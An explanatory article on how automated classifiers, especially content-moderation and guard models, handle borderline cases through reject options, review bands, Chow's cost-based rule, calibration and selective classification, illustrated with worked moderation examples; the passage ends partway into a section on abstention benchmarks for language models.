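# Reject options, review bands and human escalation: how automated systems handle borderline cases

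## Borderline cases and the option of giving no verdict

A content classifier is a program that sorts posts, images or messages into classes, usually by whether they break a rule. Social media companies use classifiers to find posts they may want to remove. AI companies use them too, often as guard models, which are separate models that label requests to an AI assistant, or its answers, as safe or harmful. Systems that use classifiers can allow or block content, and many can also give no verdict and send the case elsewhere, most often to a person.

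Machine learning researchers call this third outcome a reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys decades of work on it. Its starting point is that an ordinary model returns an answer for every input, even when the classes are hard to tell apart or the input is unlike anything in its training data. A model with a reject option answers only when it is likely to be right, and people handle the rest.

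The cases in that remainder are often called "borderline". Philosophers of language use the term more narrowly, for cases where a word or rule neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The two uses are easy to confuse, and confusing them has practical consequences because the remedy for a hard case depends on what makes it hard.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Suppose a platform has a rule against "graphic violence" and trains a classifier on posts that people have labelled. According to the entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such a model learns features from the labelled examples, computes a value for each class and converts those values into probabilities. With only two classes, a single score between 0 and 1 is enough to express how likely the post is to break the rule. A clip of a pillow fight might get 0.03, a street fight with some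 blood 0.6 and a beheading 0.98.

A score has no effect on a post until the platform chooses a threshold, say 0.8, and removes whatever scores above it. Wherever it sets the threshold, it will leave up some posts that break the rule (missed violations, or false negatives) and remove some that follow it (false blocks, or false positives). With the same classifier, lowering the threshold means fewer missed violations and more false blocks, and raising it does the reverse. So the choice depends partly on how bad the platform thinks each mistake is, and better engineering doesn't remove the need for that judgment.

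After the attacks of October 7, 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, openly lowered the thresholds at which its classifiers removed violent and graphic posts originating in Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation, recorded in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision that Meta became less likely to leave violating posts up but more likely to remove posts that broke no rule.

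A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of mistake a system tends to make. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a set of language models on the same items, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama's accuracy was 54% and OLMo's was 68%, so someone who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that OLMo was the better moderator and would not know how many harmful items it missed.

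A third outcome can also go wrong if the classifier's scores are poorly calibrated. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match frequencies, so that about 70% of the posts it scores 0.7 break the rule. A classifier can rank nearly every bad post above nearly every harmless one and still give scores that are far too high. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest guard models at telling safe content from unsafe, but their confidence estimates were less reliable.

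A model's reported probability can differ greatly from the share of people who agree with its label. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that groups of people had rated for toxicity. Where the model reported a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of the raters had called it toxic. Because this compares the score with the share of raters who objected, part of the gap may come from raters disagreeing about what "toxic" means, as well as from the model's scores being too high.

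Overconfidence can be partly corrected. Hu fitted one correction factor per model and cut calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. The correction did not change the models' labels or the ranking of items by certainty, so it makes the confidence scores more accurate but does not help identify hard cases the model had missed.

Calibration matters here because systems usually create a third outcome with two thresholds. The platform might allow every post that scores below 0.3, remove every post that scores above 0.8 and give no automatic verdict on the rest. The range between the thresholds is an abstention band, or a review band if its cases go to people. If an overconfident model pushes most of its scores towards 0 and 1, few posts will fall in the band, even if many deserve review.

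### Vague words and their borderline cases

A classifier would have scores, thresholds and errors even if its rule were as precise as "posted before noon". "Graphic" differs from "before noon" because it is a vague predicate, a descriptive word or phrase that has borderline cases. Footage of a beheading is clearly graphic and footage of a scraped knee is clearly not, but fluent speakers hesitate or disagree about bloodied faces, deep cuts and old burns.

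More facts do not always resolve a borderline case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting Mary's siblings settles whether the first sentence is true, but the second can remain unclear because "many" doesn't mean a fixed number. "Graphic" is harder to apply, since it depends on several things at once (how much blood, how deep the wound, how visible the suffering) and ordinary usage provides no agreed way to weigh them.

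The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* separates relative borderline cases from absolute ones. A case is borderline only relative to the methods already tried if some further method would settle it, and absolutely borderline if no possible method of inquiry could. The entry's example is a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not just by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that leaves doubt, consult a weight-for-height chart, though the chart does not account for muscle. If no possible method could settle the question, the problem lies with the concept of obesity rather than the measurements.

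New evidence can settle a relative borderline case. The same entry mentions murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. No comparable discovery could reveal the smallest number of grains that makes a heap.

A moderation team meets both relative and absolute borderline cases. A pale shape in a dark, shaky video may be an exposed organ or a piece of cloth. This case is relative because a sharper copy would show which it is. A bright, steady video of a moderately deep cut is an absolute case, if anything in moderation is, because viewers can see all there is to see and still not know whether to call it graphic.

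Platforms can reduce the number of borderline cases by writing more specific rules. For videos of people outside medical contexts, Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* prohibits dismemberment, visible innards, burning or charred persons, and throat-slitting. This helps a great deal, but the more specific terms have borderline cases too. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes a video in which someone peels the skin from their hand. Meta removed it and later restored it, on the grounds that it showed only surface flesh and that the burns did not seem "severe enough" to break the rule. In another of the Board's cases, a video of people burned in a gas explosion, Meta cited the absence of redness, blistering, sloughing or weeping fluid. The published rule lists none of those signs and sets no degree of severity. Reviewers who have such a checklist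 can settle more cases than they could with the public wording alone, but presumably not all, since they must still judge how red skin has to be to count as redness.

### Three sources of a hard case

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) lists several reasons people disagree about a post: differences in values, missing context, unclear policies, poor-quality items and noise from labellers. For a system that must choose what to do next, it helps to distinguish three sources of difficulty, each illustrated below with an invented post.

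Classifier uncertainty means that the model cannot determine which label is right, although a better model or a person might. Suppose a cook posts a video of herself breaking open pomegranates in a dim kitchen, her hands red to the wrists. A classifier trained on many examples of blood and few of pomegranates gives the video a score of 0.55. The rule clearly allows the video, and anyone who watches for five seconds can tell that it is harmless.

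Request ambiguity means that the text or request can be read in more than one way, and more context would show which reading is right. Suppose someone writes, "Full clip of Dan getting slaughtered goes up at nine." In a chess club's group, this means Dan lost a game, but under a news story about a kidnapping, it could mean that a video of his killing will be posted. Even a very good model, or a person, would be right to hesitate if they saw only the sentence and not the thread around it.

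Policy vagueness means that a rule's wording leaves a case unsettled even for someone who knows all the facts. For example, a boxer posts a sharp photograph of his face an hour after a fight, with one eye swollen shut, a split eyebrow and some blood on his chin, and captions it "lost on points". All the relevant facts are known, but it is still unclear whether the picture is graphic violence, and a second reviewer or a larger model would have the same facts.

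The pomegranates and the message about Dan are at most relative borderline cases, since some further step would settle them. Only the boxer might be an absolute one. The platform could get an answer by adding a line about facial injuries to its rule, but it would be changing the rule rather than discovering what the old one required.

Writers use "vagueness" and "ambiguity" in different ways. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word has many possible precise readings that lie close together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two, because a speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which meaning he intended, but cannot settle a borderline case that way. The Stanford usage suits moderation better, because asking whoever wrote the message about Dan what he meant would probably resolve it, but asking the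 boxer what he meant by his photograph would not help. Hendrickx and colleagues use "ambiguity rejection" for any region where a model has not captured the relation between inputs and labels, whether or not the input has two readings.

Real disputes mix these sources of ambiguity. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators had taken contrary actions in about one case in seven. Many of these disputes concerned trolling or brigading (a coordinated raid by outsiders), where the text does not reveal what the user intended, which resembles request ambiguity. But nearly half of the disputed cases involved a bot, typically one that removed a comment which a person then restored. A crude word filter can produce that result even when the rule is clear. The communities had volunteered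 to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so one in seven is a poor estimate for Reddit as a whole.

### What a system can do instead of deciding

The simplest option is for the classifier to abstain and return no label. Someone still has to decide what happens to the post in the meantime, because leaving it up in effect permits it for now.

Most large systems therefore specify where an undecided case goes next. A post sent to review joins a queue for human moderators. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's systems might remove a post when there was near-certainty that it broke the rules, and ranked it for review teams when there was less certainty. Meta's more recent *How review teams work* still assigns people the cases that the technology misses or on which it "needs more input".

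Demotion leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. Meta demotes two groups of posts that are easy to confuse. *Content Likely Violating our Community Standards* covers posts that Meta's systems predict are violations, such as graphic violence, but that nobody has confirmed. Meta's guidelines, updated in July 2025, also describe demoting certain "borderline" content, such as gory images, that breaks no rule but may come close. A post in the first group may turn out to be a flagrant violation, while Meta may have correctly judged a gory image in the second to be allowed.

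An AI assistant can ask the user what a request is for, but a classifier working through millions of posts cannot. In Meta's policy, the nearest equivalent to asking for clarification is a short set of rules that Meta enforces only with additional information. For example, Meta will remove footage of a person's violent death when a family member asks and a record or report confirms the death.

Escalation passes a case to a person or team with more authority, time or information, which can change the outcome even when the content stays the same. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) concerns two videos of dead and badly injured people that Meta had removed. After the Board brought the videos to its attention, Meta considered their medical setting and their captions, which raised awareness of the killings. It then restored both videos behind a warning screen, for adults only.

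Warning screens and age limits are usually decisions, even though they look like ways of not deciding. Meta's policy puts a warning screen on still images of throat-slitting and bans most videos of it. YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* allow an age restriction instead of removal when a video supplies enough context. A system that applies such a label correctly has reached a verdict, chosen from more than two options.

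The cases that a system sets aside may not be the borderline cases of its rule. The Al-Shifa decision concerned a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems removed the video and automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that it broke the rule. When people at Meta looked again, they could not determine whether internal organs were visible, and the company placed the video on the "borderline" of violating. The Board agreed that it was hard to tell. Meta's automated system had thus twice treated as clear a case that the company itself called borderline. The reverse would happen with the pomegranate video, whose score would place it in the review band even though it is not a borderline case of the rule.

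These engineered categories may or may not match the rule's borderline cases, so each system has to be checked. If a review band contains mostly pomegranates, a better classifier will gradually empty it. If it contains mostly messages about Dan, the platform should spend its money on gathering context. If it contains boxers, reviewers can still return a verdict on each one, but in doing so they will make the rule more precise, whether or not anyone has asked them to.

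## Chow's rule: when declining to decide costs less than deciding

The standard rule for when a classifier should give no answer comes from work on machines that read cheques. Chow (1957), at the Burroughs Corporation, studied how such a machine should recognise numerals printed in magnetic ink. The machine magnetised each character and passed it under a read head, which produced a voltage that varied with the character's shape. Worn print and electrical noise distorted the signal, so a damaged 3 could produce nearly the same voltage as an 8. Chow's design had a channel for each character, another for rejection, and a network that compared them.

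Chow treated the choice between channels as a statistical decision. He assigned costs to errors, rejections and correct readings, and worked out which system had the lowest expected cost. Highleyman (1962) credits him with the general solution for any set of costs. Chow's second paper on the subject, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), related the error rate to the share of characters rejected. Researchers now usually cite this paper as the source of the rule. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in the anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

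Every numeral on a cheque has a correct reading, because someone printed a 3 or an 8. A rejected numeral is therefore only a relative borderline case, and a clerk holding the cheque can usually settle it. A platform that applies the same rule to "graphic violence" may also face absolute borderline cases.

### The rule when all errors cost the same

In the simplest version, a correct answer costs 0, any error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Let q be the probability of the likeliest class. If the system accepts that class, it will be wrong with probability 1 − q, so its expected cost is 1 − q. Rejecting costs c whatever the right answer is. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when 1 − q is greater than c, which is the same as

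q < 1 − c.

Suppose the machine gives a smudged numeral a 0.7 probability of being an 8. If an error costs 1 and a correct reading costs 0, reading the numeral as an 8 has an expected cost of 0.3. The machine should therefore reject the numeral if a rejection costs 0.2, but read it as an 8 if a rejection costs 0.4.

Chow's rule depends only on relative costs. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, write the general form of the rejection cost c as (w<sub>r</sub> − w<sub>c</sub>)/(w<sub>e</sub> − w<sub>c</sub>), where w<sub>r</sub>, w<sub>c</sub> and w<sub>e</sub> are the costs of rejecting, being correct and making an error. If misreading a cheque costs $10, having a clerk look at it costs 50 cents and a correct reading costs nothing, c is 0.05, so the machine should accept only readings that are at least 95% likely to be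 right.

With two classes, rejection is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the more likely class has a probability of at least 0.5, and accepting it has an expected cost of at most 0.5. When c is below 0.5, the system rejects cases whose probability of being a violation lies between c and 1 − c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021), c is 0.2, so the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8.

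The limit rises with the number of classes. If ten numerals are equally likely, any guess has a 90% chance of being wrong, so rejecting at a cost of 0.8 is still better than guessing. Charoenphakdee and colleagues nevertheless keep c below 1/2, as most researchers do, which ensures that the system rejects whenever its best guess is less than 50% likely to be right.

The rejection cost also sets the largest number of cases the system will reject to avoid one error. With two classes and c at 0.2, that number is five, because the classifier would be wrong on one in five of the cases at the edges of the band. In the middle of the band, where the probability is 0.5, the system rejects two cases for each error it avoids. The classifier would therefore have been right on at least half of the cases it rejected, so the band isn't necessarily too wide just because reviewers mostly agree with what the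 classifier would have decided.

If the probabilities are exact, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same reject rate, because Chow's rule rejects the cases it would be most likely to misclassify.

### When the two errors cost different amounts

A platform will seldom think that leaving up a beheading is exactly as bad as removing a harmless video. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, M the cost of a missed violation, F the cost of a false block and r the cost of a review. Real reviewers make mistakes and have limited time, but suppose for now that they are always right and always available. The platform then has three options with these expected costs:

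- Allowing the post costs pM.
- Blocking it costs (1 − p)F.
- Sending it to review costs r.

Review is cheaper than allowing the post when r < pM, which means p > r/M. It is cheaper than blocking the post when r < (1 − p)F, which means p < 1 − r/F. The review band is the range where both are true:

r/M < p < 1 − r/F.

This range contains something only if r/M is smaller than 1 − r/F, and rearranging that gives

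r < MF/(M + F).

Without reviewers, a platform would allow posts with a low p and block posts with a high p, switching at p = F/(M + F), where both choices have the same expected cost. Automatic decisions have their highest expected cost at this point, and that cost is the limit, MF/(M + F). If a review costs more than this, it is not worthwhile for any post. Setting M and F to 1 gives a limit of 1/2, as in Chow's simpler rule for two classes.

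Suppose a missed violation costs 10 and a false block costs 4. If a review costs 1, the platform should review posts with p between 0.10 and 0.75. If a review costs 2, the band shrinks to 0.20 to 0.50. The band closes when a review costs about 2.86, leaving a single threshold of 0.286.

| Cost of a review | Allow below | Block above | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.825 |
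| 1 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| about 2.86 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

Each extra unit of review cost raises the lower edge by 1/M, or 0.10, and lowers the upper edge by 1/F, or 0.25. The upper edge moves faster because a false block costs less than a missed violation. As review costs rise, the platform therefore stops reviewing likely violations sooner than it stops reviewing likely harmless posts.

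If the scores are calibrated, the street fight video has a 0.6 probability of violating the rules and the pomegranate video 0.55. When a review costs 1, both go to a reviewer, who restores the pomegranate video in five seconds. Blocking has an expected cost of 1.6 for the street fight video and 1.8 for the pomegranate video, so when a review costs 2, the platform removes both without review.

The width of the band therefore depends on prices, such as reviewers' wages, and can change while the wording of the rule and the posts stay the same. A photograph of a boxer's swollen face might fall inside the band one month and outside it the next, even though it is just as unclear in both months whether the picture is graphic. So a wide band is not evidence of a vague rule, and narrowing the band does not make the rule clearer.

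The cost of review can also differ from post to post. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies by case. Suppose reviewing a one-line comment costs 0.5 and reviewing a long video costs 2 because it takes longer. If each has a probability p of 0.6 of breaking the rules, the comment should go to a reviewer and the video should come down automatically. At a p of 0.15, the comment should still go to a reviewer, but the video should stay up.

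The formula for the upper edge, 1 − r/F, does not include M. If the platform decides that missed violations are twice as bad as it had thought, M rises from 10 to 20. With a review cost of 1, the lower edge falls from 0.10 to 0.05, but the upper edge stays at 0.75. The platform sends more posts to review but automatically removes the same number as before.

This bears on Meta's decision to lower its removal thresholds after October 7, 2023. In the model, a greater fear of missed violations would not by itself justify lowering them as long as reviews remained available at the same cost. Lowering them would make sense if the cost of review had risen, for example because a surge of posts had overwhelmed the reviewers, or if Meta had become less concerned about false blocks. M affects the removal threshold only once the band has closed and the single threshold F/(M + F) applies.

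### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow assumed that the designer knew the style of the characters and the statistics of the noise. The machine could then calculate the exact posterior probability of each character, given the signal it had received. Guan and colleagues call exact knowledge of these probabilities "impossible in practice", and Cheng and colleagues add that they are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. Yadav's audit of toxicity scores suggests that content classifiers can also be poorly calibrated.

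Poor calibration can lead a platform to decide cases that it should send to review. Suppose that M is 10, F is 4 and r is 1, and that an overconfident classifier gives a score of 0.05 to posts that really have a 0.3 chance of breaking the rule. The platform allows them at an expected cost of 3 each, when a review would have cost 1. If the classifier gives a score of 0.9 to posts whose real chance is 0.6, the platform blocks them at an expected cost of 1.6 each, which is also more than the cost of a review.

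For some posts, it is unclear what the true probability would be. The boxer's photograph, for example, may have no correct label that even a perfect reviewer could find. A score of 0.5 might then be a good forecast of how people would label the picture, but it would not be the probability that the picture is graphic.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that errors in the estimated probabilities can make Chow's rule accept or reject the wrong cases, whatever the threshold. In the paper's example, two classes overlap, and the estimated probabilities in the overlap are too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts some cases in the overestimated class that it should reject, and rejects some in the underestimated class that it should accept. Raising the threshold reduces the wrong acceptances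 but adds wrong rejections.

Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class. Suppose c is 0.2, so the system should accept any label that is at least 80% likely to be right. The classifier reports 0.9 when a "violation" label is 80% likely to be right, but only 0.7 when a "harmless" label is. With a single threshold of 0.8, the system would accept too many doubtful "violation" labels and send too many harmless posts to review. With thresholds of 0.9 for violations and 0.7 for harmless posts, it rejects the same cases as it would with exact probabilities.

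Fumera and colleagues report a proof that, for any reject rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This is unsurprising, because a designer can always set all the class thresholds to the same value. To test how much accuracy the extra thresholds add, the researchers trained two classifiers to sort pixels from satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England into five types of land, such as potatoes, carrots and bare soil. At reject rates of up to 20%, class thresholds gave better results than a single threshold with both classifiers. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 pixels on which they measured accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds will nearly always fit a given set of pixels better than one, so the experiment does not show how large the gain would be on new images.

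Class thresholds also can't separate two posts that have the same label and the same score. If a pomegranate video and a video of a real wound both score 0.9, any threshold that sends one to review also sends the other.

### Choosing thresholds from a ROC curve

A platform can avoid treating the scores as probabilities by counting the mistakes each threshold produces on labelled examples. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve summarizes these counts by plotting, for each threshold, the share of violations the classifier catches against the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags.

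*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) uses the curve to find both edges of the band. The designer draws the curve's convex hull, which is the outline of a string stretched tight over the top of the curve. The costs and the proportion of violations determine two slopes, one for each edge. The designer finds where a straight line of each slope touches the hull, and the thresholds at those two points become the edges of the band.

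The slopes express the edges of the band as odds. With M at 10, F at 4 and r at 1, the edges of 0.10 and 0.75 correspond to odds of 1 to 9 and 3 to 1, so the slopes are 1/9 and 3 if violations and harmless posts are equally common. Tortorella's method produces a band only if the lower edge has a smaller slope than the upper edge. When correct decisions earn no reward, that condition becomes r < MF/(M + F), as before.

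Tortorella tried the method on medical records from 768 women of Pima Indian heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes. He trained one neural network and applied seven sets of costs to its output, keeping the cost of a rejection the same. Four of the seven produced no band. A band appeared only when the penalty for missing a case of diabetes was at least twice the reward for detecting one. It ran from 0.20 to 0.25 at first, then widened to 0.10 to 0.90 when Tortorella quadrupled the penalties for errors. With the wider band, the system rejected 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without.

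The women and the network were the same throughout, so the experiment clearly shows that changing the assigned costs alone can create a band and then widen it. It is weaker evidence about where the band's edges should be, because Tortorella used 80% of the records for training, which left only about 150 women for drawing the curve and testing the result.

*On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects Tortorella's ROC method with a generalised form of Chow's rule, and Guan and colleagues describe the two as theoretically equivalent when the rule allows for different costs. In practice, the ROC method, unlike Chow's rule, still works when scores are too high or too low, as long as they rank the posts correctly. But it depends on the proportion of violations. If a war doubles the share of posts that show real violence, both slopes change and the old thresholds no longer give the lowest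 cost.

Chow's rule also requires someone to assign values to M, F and r, which platforms may be unable or unwilling to do. Guan and colleagues replace these costs with two limits, one on the share of violations the system may reject and one on the share of harmless cases it may reject. Their algorithm starts with thresholds at the two ends of the curve, where it rejects everything, and moves them inwards until it meets both limits.

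The separate limits matter when one class is rare. Guan and colleagues ran an earlier method, which limited only the overall reject rate, on a data set about abalone (sea snails) in which only 8% of the examples were positive. With a limit of 30% and equal error costs, it rejected 73% of the positive examples. Their own method, with a limit of 30% for each class, rejected 28% of them. A moderation team that watched only the total size of its review queue could similarly miss that most violations were ending up there. Setting the limits still involves a judgment about costs, since a team that accepts more rejections in one class is in effect assigning them a lower cost.

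### Learning the band during training

To apply Chow's rule, a system only has to determine whether p is below, inside or above the band, so it doesn't need the exact value. When the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8, posts with p values of 0.88 and 0.96 get the same treatment. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this fact to avoid estimating probabilities.

The method trains two ordinary classifiers with different penalties for mistakes. Training penalizes the first classifier four times as heavily for a false block as for a missed violation, so ideally it labels a post a violation only when p, the probability of a violation, is above 0.8. The second has the opposite penalties, so ideally it labels a post a violation whenever p is above 0.2. The system blocks the post if both label it a violation, allows it if both label it harmless, and declines to decide if they disagree. The same method works when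 the two mistakes are not equally serious. For a band from 0.10 to 0.75, a designer would penalize missed violations nine times as heavily as false blocks in one classifier, and false blocks three times as heavily as missed violations in the other.

Two classifiers trained separately can contradict each other. One that should flag only posts very likely to break the rule may flag a post that the other classifies as harmless. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, prevent this by learning both boundaries together. They make two copies of every training example, add a number to each to mark which copy it is, and penalize errors differently on the two copies. A single classifier trained on all the copies produces two boundaries that cannot cross, and the region between them is the band.

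Other researchers have built rejection into the classifier itself. Roli (2002), in *Support Vector Machines with Embedded Reject Option*, did this for support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Earlier designers trained the machine and then applied a reject threshold to its outputs. Roli's method set the reject region during training, and it performed better in preliminary tests on character recognition. Sousa and Cardoso object that such methods make training a non-standard problem that is hard to solve efficiently, which is one reason they preferred to keep an ordinary classifier and change its training data.

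Building the reject region into training also means building in the costs, so if the price of a review doubles, a platform may have to retrain its classifiers. With calibrated scores, it could move two thresholds instead.

All of these methods learn from examples and can fail on a post unlike any in their training data. A cheque reader trained only on numerals may give a coffee stain a 0.99 probability of being a 7, which puts the stain well outside the reject region. Hendrickx and colleagues call the remedy novelty rejection. Typically a separate program compares each input with the training data and stops unfamiliar ones before they reach the classifier. Such a filter could catch a new kind of violent footage that the classifier would have scored at 0.02. It could also stop the first pomegranate video, because it detects only whether a post is unfamiliar, not whether the rule is clear.

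## Selective classification: trading coverage for accuracy

The costs in Chow's rule can be hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of setting them for an autopilot that can hand the car back to its driver.

Selective classification replaces these costs with two quantities: coverage, the share of cases the classifier decides itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those cases. The designer fixes one and optimizes the other. A platform with enough reviewers for 30% of its posts would fix coverage at 70% and minimize selective risk. A hospital that tolerates one wrong automatic reading in a hundred would fix selective risk at 1% and maximize the number of scans the system reads alone.

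### A risk–coverage curve from ten posts

Suppose a classifier has labelled ten posts as violent or harmless, and a reviewer has checked the labels. The table ranks the posts by confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the label it chose. The pillow fight scored 0.03 for breaking the rule, so its "harmless" label has a confidence of 0.97.

| Post | Confidence | Reviewer agrees? | Coverage | Selective risk |
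|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beheading | 0.98 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| Pillow fight | 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| Scraped knee | 0.94 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| Charred body | 0.91 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| Horror-film make-up | 0.88 | no | 50% | 20% |
| Football tackle | 0.81 | yes | 60% | 16.7% |
| Stabbing in a dark street | 0.74 | yes | 70% | 14.3% |
| Boxer's swollen face | 0.66 | no | 80% | 25% |
| Street fight with some blood | 0.60 | yes | 90% | 22.2% |
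| Pomegranates | 0.55 | no | 100% | 30% |

Each row gives the result if the classifier decides that post and every post above it, and abstains on the rest. In the row for the stabbing video, it has decided seven posts and got one wrong, so its selective risk is 1/7. Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. The curve rises at each error and falls between errors, so slightly more coverage sometimes lowers the error rate. To keep selective risk at or below 15%, the platform should stop at 70% coverage, with a threshold between 0.66 and 0.74.

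That 15% is an average over the accepted posts, whereas Chow's rule is applied to each post separately. If the scores are calibrated, the stabbing video has a 26% chance of being mislabelled, and the platform accepts it only because safer posts bring the average down. A designer who picks a threshold of 0.7 is also implicitly treating a review as 30% as bad as an error, because Chow's rule gives the same threshold at that ratio.

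Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which here is about 0.13, the average of the ten risks. If the classifier had ranked its three errors last, the area would be about 0.06. A random ranking has the same expected risk at every coverage level, here 30%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random ranking as the baseline for its scores.

The curve depends only on how the confidence score ranks the cases, so Hu's correction for overconfident models would not change it. A different confidence score can change it a lot. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was the network's highest output probability, and the second measured how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and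 more than 20% with the second.

The curve also depends on who checked the classifier's labels. The classifier labeled the boxer's photograph harmless and the reviewer labeled it graphic, so the classifier's label counts as an error. If a second reviewer had labeled the photograph harmless, the platform could have met its 15% limit at 90% coverage.

### A guarantee on the error rate

A threshold chosen from ten posts may have a low error rate only by luck. The classifier got the top four posts right, but a classifier that is wrong half the time would also get all four right one time in sixteen.

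Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for luck. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled cases held out from training. The designer chooses a target for selective risk and a small probability, δ, that the guarantee will fail. The algorithm then searches for a threshold:

1. It sorts the held-out cases by confidence and tries a threshold near the middle.
2. It counts the errors among the cases above the threshold and works out an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the rate at which so few errors would turn up only with a small probability.
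3. If the bound is below the target, it lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Then it repeats the test.

Trying many thresholds gives luck more chances, so the algorithm divides δ by the number of attempts. With 5,000 held-out cases it makes 13.

The bound is easy to calculate for a single threshold with no errors above it. If the true error rate is b, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − b)<sup>n</sup>, and setting this equal to δ and solving for b gives the bound. With δ at 0.05, four correctly classified posts show only that the error rate is below about 53%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 correctly classified posts in a row.

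Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on photographs, with δ set to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it labelled every picture. With a target error rate of 1%, it labelled 79% of the test pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong. Coverage was lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the network labelled only 21% of the pictures with a 2% target. In every test they report, the error rate stayed below the bound.

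The method does not guarantee any level of coverage. If the confidence score ranks cases badly, the system may have to abstain on nearly every case, or the bound may be well above the target.

The guarantee also assumes that the held-out cases and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Posts on a platform often violate this assumption. For example, a threshold certified before a war carries no guarantee once footage of the war starts to arrive. And because selective risk is an average, it can be 1% overall but much higher for posts in a particular dialect.

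### Ambiguity and novelty

Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. Ambiguity abstention occurs when more than one label looks likely, and outlier abstention, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection, occurs when the input is unlike the training data. Her running example is a classifier that uses two cell measurements to sort tumours into benign and malignant.

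Suppose this classifier computes a weighted sum z of the measurements, with weights learned in training, and converts z into a probability of malignancy with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The boundary between the classes is at z = 0, where the probability is 0.5. Benign and malignant tumours with similar measurements lie near that boundary. A z of 0.2, for example, gives a probability of 0.55, so a confidence threshold will catch these ambiguous cases.

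Suppose someone types a perimeter of 1,520 micrometres instead of 152. If larger perimeters count towards malignancy, z becomes very large and the probability comes out close to 1. No tumour in the training data had a perimeter anywhere near this large, yet the classifier's confidence is higher than it was for the real measurement. This happens because the score reflects how far the input is from the line between the classes, and an input far from that line can also be far from all the training data.

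Some unfamiliar inputs land near the line by chance, as the pomegranate video did with its score of 0.55. The horror-film make-up, at 0.88, may be an unfamiliar input that landed farther away. To catch it by raising the threshold, the platform would also have to send reviewers the football tackle and the stabbing video, which the classifier got right.

A separate novelty filter can catch more of these cases. But Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the filter shares no information with the classifier, so it cannot take the classifier's mistakes into account. A system that needs to catch both kinds of case usually needs both checks.

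Ambiguity abstention still groups cases that need different remedies. Hendrickx and colleagues note that classes can overlap because the input lacks a relevant feature, in which case more training data of the same kind will not help. The message about Dan, seen without its thread, is one such case. The boxer's photograph could get the same middling score because the people who labelled similar pictures disagreed about what "graphic" covers.

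### Abstention benchmarks for language models

A language model can abstain in words, for instance by saying "I don't know" or asking for a missing detail. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models did this, using 20 data sets with more than 35,000 questions. The questions that call for abstention cover six scenarios: the answer is unknown, the premise is false, the information may be out of date, the answer is subjective, the context lacks a detail, or the user's intent is unclear. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

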